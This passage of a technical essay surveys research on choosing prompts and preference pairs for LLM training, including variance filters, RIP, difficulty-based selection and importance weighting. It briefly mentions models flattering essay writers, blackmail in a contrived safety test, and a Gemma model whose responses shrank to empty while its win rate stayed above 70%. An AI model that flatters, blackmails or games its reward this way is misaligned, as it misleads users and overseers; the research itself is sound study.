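If the effects of earlier training usually persist, the case against variance filters is weaker for good behaviour the model has already learned. A model that already tells users it is an AI will probably continue to do so after a short preference run with no prompts on the subject. It may have learned the behaviour during fine-tuning, so it may not need the dropped prompts, as the bias argument assumes it does. A developer could easily check this by asking the dropped questions again after training, and would need to restore only those on which the behaviour had worsened.

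Persistence is a problem when the settled behaviour is bad. A model that flatters the writer of every poor essay will probably keep doing so, for the same reasons that the truthful model stays truthful. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found this persistence in technical errors. They fine-tuned a model to diagnose failures in the training of other models, then trained it with GRPO for 60 steps. Its score rose by only 0.22 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Most of the remaining errors were identical from one sample to the next, which probably left GRPO with little to learn from.

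Removing bad examples from supervised fine-tuning data isn't always enough to correct such habits. Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that filtering out examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. A developer who wants candid essay reviews may therefore need to add examples of candour as well as remove examples of flattery.

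The timing of those additions matters too. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's parameters much more than reinforcement learning does, and suggests that this is why fine-tuning tends to erase what a model learned in earlier reinforcement learning. It is therefore safer to add written examples of candour before preference training than after it, when they could undo the refusals the model had just learned from the contested prompts.

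## What experiments on choosing prompts have found

Guo and colleagues trained on the prompts whose responses differed most and got slightly better models. Other researchers discarded such prompts and got much larger gains. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings on preference data as contradictory, with some studies favouring pairs with a large gap between the two scores and others a small one.

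Part of the confusion comes from treating the choice of which prompts to train on and the choice of which two responses to pair for each prompt as one decision. A rule about score gaps can affect either choice, with different consequences for learned values. Dropping the hacking prompt removes the subject of hacking from the training data, while choosing a different pair of responses to it changes what the model learns about hacking.

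### High variance as a sign of a bad prompt

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, assume that a model's responses to a vague or garbled prompt vary widely and that the worst of them are poor. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), therefore treats wide variation as a reason to drop a prompt, whereas a variance filter would keep it.

They took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, sampled 64 responses to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and paired the best response with the worst. In the most successful version, a prompt had to pass three rules:

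- The rejected response scored above the median for rejected responses.
- The rejected response was longer than the median.
- The gap between the chosen and rejected scores was below the median.

Only 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts passed the filter. After DPO on those, the model won 57.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, corrected for length, compared with 48.4% after DPO on the full set. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 37.9 to 43.1. A 70-billion-parameter model gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 54.3% to 67.7%. These gains are several times as large as those Guo and colleagues found for the opposite policy.

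However, the gap rule accounts for little of the improvement. Filtering with only the two rules about the rejected response left 6,762 prompts, and the model trained on them reached a length-corrected win rate of 57.1%. Adding the gap rule raised this by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, although the win rate without length correction rose by 4.3 points. On HelpSteer2, where people had scored the responses, the best filter used only the length of the rejected response and raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%.

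The gap rule has some effect when used alone. Yu and colleagues trained models on the half of the WildChat prompts with the smallest gaps, the half with the largest gaps, and the full set, then used ArmoRM to score the models' responses to separate prompts. The average score was 0.1854 for the small-gap half, 0.1831 for the full set and 0.1799 for the large-gap half. The order was the same on HelpSteer2. The two halves are equal in size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them.

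Among prompts with equally good chosen responses, the gap is widest where the rejected response is worst. In the same tests, filtering on the chosen response's score made little difference, while filtering on the rejected response's score helped at least as much as filtering on the gap. The gap may therefore work mostly as an indirect measure of how bad the rejected response is.

### What RIP removed

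Yu and colleagues also checked what kinds of prompts their rules removed. They counted a prompt as low-quality if both GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B gave it one of the two worst grades on a five-point scale. They counted a prompt as unsafe if either model refused to answer it for safety reasons at least once in three tries.

| Rule | Low-quality prompts remaining | Unsafe prompts remaining |
|---|---|---|
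| No filter | 22.9% | 12.27% |
| Score of rejected response | 10.4% | 0.04% |
| Length of rejected response | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| Reward gap | 17.7% | 8.07% |
| All three | 8.9% | 0.00% |

The rules about the rejected response account for the removal of unsafe prompts, since either one alone removes almost all of them. Refusals tend to be short and to get low scores from the reward model, so a prompt that the model sometimes refuses usually has a short, low-scoring rejected response.

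The gap rule reduced the share of unsafe prompts from 12% to 8.07%, about two thirds of the original share. If the rule kept exactly half of the prompts, then about 16.5% of the discarded half were unsafe, and keeping that large-gap half instead would have raised the unsafe share. This fits the expectation that a variance filter gives requests like the hacking prompt more than their normal share of training.

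None of these figures measures a model's safety. Yu and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, but they name one as an obvious next step. They suggest that filtering out unsafe prompts might make a model safer, which is possible because some of the dropped pairs would have taught it to comply instead of refusing. But the filtered data also contain almost nothing that could teach the model to refuse, and how this affects its refusal rate is unknown.

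The rules also removed some sensible requests. One group consisted of 646 requests for a very short reply to a chat message, and about 90% of their rejected responses were in the bottom quarter for both length and score. Another group consisted of 466 requests for comic stories about fictional characters, which the model seemed to avoid writing in any detail. The rules would probably also remove "Are you an AI assistant?", since a truthful answer takes one sentence.

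RIP would not fix the flattery of essay writers either. If a model gives a candid review of a poor essay 2% of the time, 64 responses will include at least one candid review 73% of the time. A judge that rewards candour would score that review well above the worst flattering one, and RIP's gap rule would discard the prompt because the scores are too far apart. A filter that keeps only prompts whose responses get similar scores can therefore lose the same rare good response that a variance filter usually misses with five samples.

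### Choosing the pair within a prompt

A developer can also narrow the gap without dropping prompts, by pairing the best response with a less terrible one. Yu and colleagues tried this, replacing the worst response with one a quarter of the way up the ranking. The trained model's average ArmoRM score rose only from 0.1830 to 0.1842, compared with 0.1898 for RIP. The change made no difference on AlpacaEval, though scores on two harder benchmarks rose by about 3 points. This suggests that RIP's gain comes more from removing bad prompts than from avoiding bad pairings.

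*Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that the best response to use as the rejected one scores about two standard deviations below the average, rather than the lowest of all. How much this matters depends on the number of samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 5 responses is typically 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and the worst of 64 is about 2.3 below. The usual rule of rejecting the worst response therefore rarely goes far below the recommended point when there are only a handful of samples, but with dozens it often picks a response so bad that the model learns little from the comparison.

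Studies of existing pairs have mostly found that pairs with wide score gaps make better training data. Lin and colleagues, in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how much the loss on a sample of pairs differs from the expected loss over all pairs. This error is smaller when score differences are large and consistent, and reward models trained on such pairs were more accurate. Wibisono and colleagues assume access to a perfect reward model, which removes doubt about which response is better. In their experiments, pairs with wide gaps gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, particularly with small models. Training on only the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

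*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps between the rewards implied by the policy. This is compatible with keeping pairs that have wide gaps in the judge's scores. A small implied gap means that the policy does not yet separate the two responses, while a wide gap in the judge's scores means that the label is probably right. One pair can have both properties, for example when a judge strongly prefers a refusal and the policy has no preference.

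### Difficult prompts, difficult pairs and their order

These studies also define "difficult" in several ways. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) call a prompt difficult if the model's responses to it have a low average reward. Unlike variance, average reward separates good answers from bad ones.

One experiment compared DPO on the most difficult quarter of UltraFeedback prompts with DPO on the same number of prompts from the rest, using five responses per prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

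| Starting model | Before DPO | Difficult quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The strongest model learned about as much from the difficult prompts as from the others. For the Tulu model, dropping the most difficult 30% of prompts raised the win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, while dropping a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. The comparison with random dropping makes this one of the more convincing results in favour of filtering.

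Xiao and colleagues also tried keeping the difficult prompts and improving their chosen responses. Sampling 20 responses and choosing the best didn't help. Neither did taking the chosen response from a 70-billion-parameter model for the most difficult fifth of prompts, and doing so for the most difficult two fifths lowered the win rate to 26.1%. Inserting another model's candid reviews into DPO pairs may therefore fail to teach candour, although AlpacaEval measures general quality and might not register an improvement in candour.

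In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measure the difficulty of preference pairs by training a model on half of the data and computing its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. Pairs with high loss count as difficult. Dropping the most difficult 40% or 50% of pairs improved results across four models and two datasets. Larger models could handle more difficult pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

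This filter could select pairs by their verdicts, because the loss depends on which response won. If a model has correctly learned that people prefer a refusal in 60% of comparisons, a new verdict for refusal has a loss of 0.51 and one for compliance has a loss of 0.92, so the filter removes verdicts for compliance first. Gao and colleagues showed that reversing the labels of the most difficult pairs didn't help, so these pairs were not mainly labelling mistakes. We would expect the same result if many of them recorded real differences of opinion.

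Some researchers keep the difficult examples but present them last, an approach called a *curriculum*. Curry-DPO, a method from 2024, builds several pairs for each prompt and trains on those with the clearest differences first. Later tests found little or no benefit from ordering. Gao and colleagues found that nearly all of their gain came from leaving out difficult pairs, since the easy ones worked about as well in random order. When Xiao and colleagues trained on all their prompts from easy to difficult, the win rate was 33.8%, compared with 34.4% in random order. A curriculum is attractive for preserving values because it drops no examples, but these results give developers little other reason to use one.

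### Random selection as a baseline

Many of these studies compare a filtered dataset only with the full one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead compares active selection with random selection under the same labelling budget. It uses online DPO, in which the model generates new responses throughout training.

The active method first picks the prompts whose responses have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the widest gap in the policy's implied rewards. Neither step uses the judge. Entropy reflects differences in wording as well as in substance, and a wide implied gap often means that the policy has already learned to separate the two responses. The experiment is therefore a fair test of one kind of active learning, but only an indirect test of filters based on a judge's scores.

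The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, and active selection in the other 10. Random choice won all six comparisons with GPT-5 or its smaller versions as the judge. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting point 54.7% of the time after random choice and 49.0% after active selection. Each cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice.

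Win rates sometimes rose while models deteriorated. When the weak reward model was the judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons even though their accuracy on standard tests had dropped by over 10 points. When asked what naphthalene does, one of these models replied that Trump had won a fair election.

The strongest evidence for active selection comes from Gemma-2B, the model that collapsed most readily on harmlessness data. It lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy under one judge and 12.4 under another with random selection, but its accuracy hardly changed with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection can stabilize fragile models. But each average covers only three runs, and their spread suggests that a single collapse could account for much of the loss. On UltraFeedback, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random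 selection, while Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method under one of the judges. Chance may explain which runs collapsed at least as well as the selection method does.

### When variance is only noise

The strongest recent evidence for a variance filter comes from training agents, models that act over many steps. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) rank prompts by the variance of their rewards at every training step, then keep the top ones until these account for 90% of the total variance. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this raised a small model's success rate from 12.9% to 23.6%. Keeping every prompt but training only on each prompt's best and worst attempts gave 16.8%, so in this case choosing prompts helped more than choosing attempts.

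They also trained separate models on each quarter of the prompts, from highest variance to lowest. The success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The number of prompts was the same for each quarter, and the difference between the top and bottom halves is far larger than in Guo and colleagues' DPO experiments. One likely reason is that winner-takes-all labels give DPO full-sized updates even on low-variance prompts.

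Wang and colleagues attribute the harm from low-variance prompts to regularization, meaning a penalty for leaving the reference policy and a bonus for varied responses. Both push equally hard on every prompt, so when rewards barely differ, regularization dominates the update and the model drifts towards stock reasoning that sounds varied but hardly depends on the problem. This complicates the case for keeping settled prompts to limit drift, because whether regularization on them is desirable depends on its form. The penalty helps preserve a truthful answer about being an AI, but a bonus for variety would push the model away from giving that answer every time.

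The same study shows where reward variance stops being useful. The variance for a prompt $x$ has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}_y\big[\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,y]\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}[R \mid x,y]\big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $y$ is what the model does. The first term comes from differences in the model's behaviour, which training can reinforce or discourage. The second comes from luck, as when the same action leads to different results, but a filter measures only the sum of the two terms.

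Wang and colleagues tested this in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses ice and may slide in a direction it didn't choose. They increased the randomness of its movements in stages. The filter gave a clear advantage at up to 50% randomness but none at 80% to 100%, where much of the variance came from luck.

In preference training, inconsistent scoring by the judge can add to the measured variance. A language model used as a judge may give the same response a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. If its scores are equally inconsistent on every prompt, the ranking of prompts stays roughly the same. If they are more inconsistent for poetry than for recipes, a variance filter will select poetry prompts for that reason alone. Averaging repeated scores reduces the problem. When Yu and colleagues used a language model as the judge, they averaged ten evaluations of each response, which cuts the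 variance from independent scoring errors to a tenth.

A filter also needs prompts that differ in variance. In two Sokoban settings, the standard deviation of variance across prompts was larger than its mean, and filtering raised success by 3 to 5 points. In a FrozenLake setting, the standard deviation was a third of the mean, and filtering lowered success by 5 points. Wang and colleagues recommend computing the ratio of standard deviation to mean before training. This takes almost no compute, but three settings are too few to show that the ratio predicts whether filtering helps in general.

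### Why the results conflict

If responses to one prompt score from 5 to 9 out of 10 and responses to another score from 1 to 5, the gap is 4 in both cases, so any measure of difference gives the same result. But the first prompt contrasts a fair response with an excellent one, while the second contrasts a terrible response with a mediocre one. Large gaps will look useful in a dataset with many prompts of the first kind and harmful in one with many of the second.

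This may explain much of the conflict between RIP's results and those of Guo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues worked largely with UltraFeedback, a curated dataset, while RIP's WildChat data contains whatever users typed, including fragments of film scripts and bare code. HelpSteer2 fits this explanation less well, since small gaps did better there too. But its responses came from ten different models, so a gap in HelpSteer2 is a weaker measure of how much any one model's responses vary.

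The starting model also affects which responses are most useful for training. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval when trained on its own responses and 3.1 points when trained on other models' responses. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from other models'. After one round of training on other models' responses, Zephyr too learned more from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need diverse responses early in preference training and high-quality ones later. A filter that works for one checkpoint may therefore not work for the next.

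*Less is More* (2025) reports gains of 3% to 8% on AlpacaEval from training on a selected tenth of UltraFeedback. Because the data is redundant, a random tenth might also produce gains, so this result supports the selection rule only if a random tenth does worse.

### Whether the studies tested values

The table separates rules that choose prompts from rules that choose pairs, and lists what the researchers measured.

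| Study | What selection kept | Main measurements | Values or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Prompts with small gaps and long, high-scoring rejected responses | General response quality | Counted unsafe prompts in the data, but did not test the models |
| Xiao and colleagues | Prompts with high average reward | General response quality | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts with high reward variance | Success at games, mathematics and other tasks | Not tested |
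| Oh and colleagues | Prompts with high entropy, then pairs with wide implied gaps | Win rates and accuracy on standard tests | Win rates on harmlessness data |
| Gao and colleagues | Pairs with low validation loss | General response quality | Not tested |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Pairs with wide gaps | Performance of reward models, DPO and GRPO | None in the published summary |
| Lin and colleagues | Pairs with wide, consistent gaps | Reward-model accuracy and alignment performance | None in the published summary |
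| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | Pairs with small implied gaps | Reward-model accuracy and win rates | Reward models' accuracy on safety comparisons |
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Pairs whose rejected response is about two standard deviations below average | General response quality | None in the published summary |

A reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons measures how well it recognizes the safer of two responses, but not how often a policy trained on the same data would write the safer one.

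Oh and colleagues come closest to measuring a value after selecting prompts by on-policy variation. On the harmlessness data, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models beat their starting points 85.5%, 85.1% and 68.5% of the time when trained on randomly chosen prompts, and 78.5%, 66.4% and 65.1% of the time with active selection. Qwen's drop is much larger than the variation between runs. But the judge was instructed to weigh harmlessness together with helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, so the models trained on actively selected prompts may have been less safe or only less thorough.

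Another of their runs shows that a win rate can be a very poor measure of a value. They trained Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data with a reward model meant to capture safety. The model's average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Empty responses avoid helping with harmful requests, but they also fail harmless ones, such as explaining a firewall. Counting the harmless questions the model answered would have exposed the failure.

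## Importance weights and other corrections

The experiments on choosing prompts compared selection rules with one another, but none tested a way to correct the mixture that a rule produces. Statisticians have a standard correction for uneven sampling. If a survey reaches too few young people, the analyst gives each young person's answer extra weight. With *importance weighting*, a developer does the same in training, multiplying each example's loss by a factor that is larger when the example was less likely to enter the training set.

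### Weights and what they cost

Suppose a model will serve prompts from a distribution $d$, but its training prompts come from another distribution $s$. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}[f(x)] = \sum_x s(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{s(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim s}[w(x)f(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{d(x)}{s(x)}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ is how common a prompt should be divided by how common it is in the training set. The identity holds only if $s(x)$ is above zero wherever $d(x)$ is.

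Take an invented set of 1,000 prompts. The developer draws 200 times, with replacement, and favours the contested prompts.

| | Settled prompts | Contested prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the set | 900 | 100 |
| Mean loss | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Share of draws | 10% | 90% |
| Weight | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 |

The true average loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105. The unweighted average over the draws tends to 0.545, about five times the true value. With the weights, the settled prompts contribute 0.1 × 9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the contested ones contribute 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.60 ≈ 0.06, for a total of 0.105.

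The weighted average is right in expectation but can be imprecise, because about 20 settled draws now carry nine tenths of the total weight. Suppose a quantity has variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the weights, such as how often the model uses bulleted lists. Its weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while the average over $n$ random draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*,

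$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{200^2}{20\times 9^2 + 180\times 0.11^2} \approx 25.$$

The 200 weighted draws therefore measure list use about as precisely as 25 random ones would. They measure the average loss much more precisely, matching about 410 random draws if every prompt has exactly its group's mean loss, because the rare contested prompts cause most of the variation in loss and the developer has drawn many of them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the best way to estimate the average loss is to draw each example with probability proportional to its loss. Here that means drawing contested prompts 57% of the time, and the weighted loss of every draw is then exactly 0.105.

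This does not help with a behaviour that appears only on settled prompts, such as telling users truthfully that they are talking to an AI. The developer has about 20 relevant draws, whereas a random sample would have had 180.

### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer and colleagues built the correction into active learning. Examples arrive one at a time, and for each one the algorithm does the following:

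1. Set a probability $p_t$ of asking for the label, based on the example and the labels so far.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with that probability.
3. On heads, get the label and store the example with weight $1/p_t$.
4. Refit the classifier to minimize the weighted loss.

After $T$ examples, the estimated loss of a classifier $h$ is

$$\hat L(h) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{Q_1}{p_1}\,\ell_1(h) + \dots + \frac{Q_T}{p_T}\,\ell_T(h)\right),$$

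where $\ell_t(h)$ is the classifier's loss on example $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected value of $Q_t$ is $p_t$, so the two cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased for every classifier. In the example of points on a line, the inner-left group would keep some chance of selection, and its weighted labels would count for their true 5% share. The algorithm would eventually find the better boundary.

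The guarantee weakens as the probabilities shrink. If $p_t$ never falls below a floor $p_{\min}$, the algorithm needs at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. With a floor of 5%, that is up to 800 times as many.

Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping every classifier that still fits the labels reasonably well and setting $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new example. $p_t$ is then small only where all these classifiers have nearly the same loss, so dividing by it can't produce a huge term. A variance filter lacks this protection because it uses only one model's responses. Those responses may all include the claim to be an AI, while the responses of another model that fits the training data equally well include the opposite claim.

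### Drawing from a fixed set

Developers usually select from a fixed set of prompts and don't pick the same one twice. Every draw then changes the chances of the remaining prompts, and the simple weights are no longer correct. Farquhar and colleagues derive two replacements. Let $N$ be the size of the set, $M$ the number of draws, $\ell_m$ the loss on the $m$-th example drawn, and $q_m$ the probability with which the rule chose it from those remaining. The *plain unbiased risk estimator* (PURE) is

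$$\tilde R_{\text{PURE}} = \frac{u_1\ell_1 + \dots + u_M\ell_M}{M}, \qquad u_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{q_m} + M - m\right).$$

The added $M - m$ makes up for examples that earlier draws have already removed. PURE gives early draws more weight than late ones, even if the selection is completely random. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE) corrects this:

$$\tilde R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

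The average weight is now 1 at every position. If selection is random, or if the developer draws the whole set, every weight is 1. For 100 draws from the invented set, LURE gives a settled prompt a weight of 8.2 on the first draw and a contested prompt a weight of 0.20. These are slightly closer to 1 than 9 and 0.11 because the draws cover a tenth of the set.

Both estimators are unbiased if, at each draw, every remaining example has some chance of being selected and the developer knows what that chance was for the one selected. The proofs also require the model to be fixed in advance. A model trained on the selected examples fits them unusually well, and weighting cannot correct for that.

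If the rule never draws settled prompts, both estimators fall short by exactly the missing prompts' contribution. In the example they converge to 0.105 − 0.045 = 0.06, so more draws do not remove the error. A larger weight on the contested prompts could happen to give 0.105, but choosing that weight deliberately would require knowing the loss on the missing prompts.

### Replacing the cut-off with a floor

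A variance filter with a hard threshold is a rule of this kind, since prompts below the threshold have no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a simple repair for such rules, which is to choose at random with some small probability and follow the rule otherwise. For a variance filter, the developer can give every prompt a probability $a(x)$ of being kept, with a higher value above the threshold and a floor below it, and then minimize

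$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\ \text{kept}}\frac{1}{a(x)}\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(x),$$

where $\ell_{\text{DPO}}(x)$ is the loss on the prompt's preference pair. Its expected value is the loss over the whole unfiltered dataset.

Guo and colleagues kept the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, about 6,000 of 60,000. The table shows what happens if the developer labels the same number of prompts but draws some of them from the other 90%. The third column compares the weight of a low-variance prompt with that of a high-variance one.

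| Share of labels for the lower nine tenths | Chance of keeping a low-variance prompt | Relative weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | None works | None |
| 10% | 1.1% | 81 | 740 |
| 25% | 2.8% | 27 | 1,840 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 9 | 3,660 |
| 90% (random choice) | 10% | 1 | 6,000 |

A tiny floor on selection probability satisfies the theory but leaves a few prompts with enormous weights. A floor that uses half the budget looks more practical because it avoids extreme weights and still makes high-variance prompts five times as likely to be selected as they would be at random.

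The same method corrects the bias from a filter that selects on noisy verdicts. In the earlier example, keeping only score gaps of at least 2 points turned a 75% preference into a 92% one. If the developer also keeps a fifth of the smaller gaps and gives each a weight of 5, the weighted share returns to 75% on average. Weights have their clearest advantage over a larger model here, because even a model that fits the filtered verdicts perfectly will learn the wrong preference.

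In group-based reinforcement learning, the right weight depends on which responses the filter examined. If the filter drops tied groups and trains on the rest, the surviving groups need no weight, because the reward objective hasn't changed. Weighting a prompt by the inverse of its survival rate would make a behaviour with a 99% pass rate count thirteen times too much. If the filter instead tests each prompt on eight responses separate from the ones used for training, that factor of thirteen is correct. In that case a floor is more convenient, because the developer sets the probability and doesn't have to estimate the pass rate.

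### What weights can't supply

Importance weights restore the unfiltered objective, including its faults, and can only amplify contrasts that are already in the data. If a model flatters the writer of every poor essay, each pair for that prompt contains two flattering reviews and no candid one, so a weight of 9 pushes the model nine times as hard towards the better flattery. In a tied group, every advantage is zero, so weighting has no effect.

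Weights can even do harm when the highest-scoring response always becomes the winner. A pair from a settled prompt then produces a full-sized update even though the scores barely differ, and the weight magnifies any quirk of the judge that decided the winner. Developers who add a floor to a DPO filter should also base the labels on the judge's probabilities, so that a near-tie pulls the model back towards indifference between the two responses.

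Even correct weights don't add examples to the settled part of the data. Van Tulder and Loog (2022) explain in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that weighting gives an undersampled region its proper total influence but can't recover the detail that more examples would have shown. Twenty prompts with a weight of 9 count as much as 180 unweighted prompts but cover only twenty situations. Van Tulder and Loog also built a dataset in which a single heavily weighted outlier often distorted the classifier. They had to choose the number of outliers carefully to get this result, so the problem may be uncommon in practice.

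They mainly study whether a different classifier can reuse examples that active learning selected for the first one. They argue that no selection can suit every later user, because every active rule undersamples examples that some other classifier needs. Published preference datasets have the same problem. A prompt that drew similar responses from the model used for filtering may draw varied responses from the next one. Publishing each prompt's selection probability with the dataset would at least let later users compute importance weights, provided every prompt had some minimum probability of being selected.

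### Weights in large networks

Farquhar and colleagues trained an image-recognition network in which selection bias and overfitting partly cancelled each other out, so removing the bias didn't help. They expect weights to help more where there is less overfitting and where the selected examples are rarer in the full data.

Byrd and Lipton (2018) raise a more general doubt in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The networks favoured the heavier class early in training, but after hundreds of passes through the data, most weights no longer had an effect. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases.

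This happens because a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower the logistic loss further by making its scores more extreme. The examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss, and in simple models the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) points out that a weight of 9 is equivalent to nine copies of an example, and copies don't change where the nearest examples are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, *L2 regularization*, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of that effect, but the effect then depended partly on the strength of the penalty.

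When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Weights alone could likewise fail to correct the effect of filtering out preference data.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues trace the problem to losses that fall off exponentially for confident correct answers, and they show that weights stay effective with a loss that falls off polynomially, which is slower. On two image datasets, their weighted loss raised test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss. The weights may need to be larger than the standard ones, since good results in their theory come from the cube of the usual weight. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) helps explain why. For the same kind of loss, a weight of $Q$ changes the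 final fit only by a factor of $Q^{1/3}$, so a weight of 9 acts like a factor of about 2. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated Byrd and Lipton's experiments with standard losses and also found that the weights had an early effect that then faded.

### One or two passes of preference training

DPO uses a logistic loss, so the effect of weights would probably fade if a developer trained on the same pairs for long enough. Preference training is usually much shorter than that. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 to stabilize. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same factor of ½ in its gradient, so a weight of 9 makes a pair's initial gradient nine times as large. In a single pass, the model sees each pair only once,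 so the weight's effect has little opportunity to fade.

In a short run, then, the weights are more likely to have too strong an effect than too weak a one. A weight of 81 acts like multiplying the learning rate by 81 for that prompt. Many training programs also cap the size of each update, which would cancel part of a large weight without the developer noticing.

The finding about overfitting is harder to apply to preference training. A single pass over the data carries less risk of overfitting than repeated training on a small labelled set, which should make importance weights more useful. But Guo and colleagues' model peaked after 64% of the full UltraFeedback run, so preference training can go on too long even when no data is repeated.

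No published study appears to have used importance weights to undo a prompt filter in DPO or reward-model training. Work on choosing preference data mostly proposes selection rules. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, for example, keeps only pairs below a threshold for both kinds of training, so the others have no chance of being selected. A direct test would be easy to design. The developer would train a separate model on each of four sets: a filtered set, a set with a minimum chance of selection but no weights, the same set with weights, and a random set of equal size. The developer would then compare the models' refusals, candour and answers about identity.

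### Weighted sampling in GRPO

The nearest experiment concerns responses rather than prompts. Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, wanted to spend less computation on the update step of GRPO. They show that the cheapest unbiased way to reach a given error is to draw example $i$ with probability

$$p_i^* \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{c_i}},$$

where $G_i$ is a limit on the size of its gradient and $c_i$ is its cost. In GRPO they replace $G_i$ with the size of the response's advantage, which tracked the true gradient closely, and use length in place of cost. They then divide each response's contribution by its probability, which keeps the objective the same.

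Suppose that 15 of 16 responses refuse a malware request and one complies. The compliant response's advantage is 15 times as large as each refusal's. If the responses are equally long, the method samples the compliant one 15 times as often as each refusal, then divides its update by the same factor so that the extra sampling doesn't give it extra weight.

Responses in tied groups have zero advantage, so they are never drawn. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tried a smoothed version, $(1-\alpha)\,p^* + \alpha\,\mathcal{U}$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every response a minimum probability of being drawn. With $\alpha$ at 1%, a response that would otherwise be excluded can be drawn, with an importance weight of 100. Its reward term is still zero, but the penalty for straying from the reference model applies to it again. The table gives the average accuracy,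 in percent, of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four mathematics tests.

| Choice of responses | Ordinary GRPO | Tied groups replaced |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 71.2 | 70.6 |
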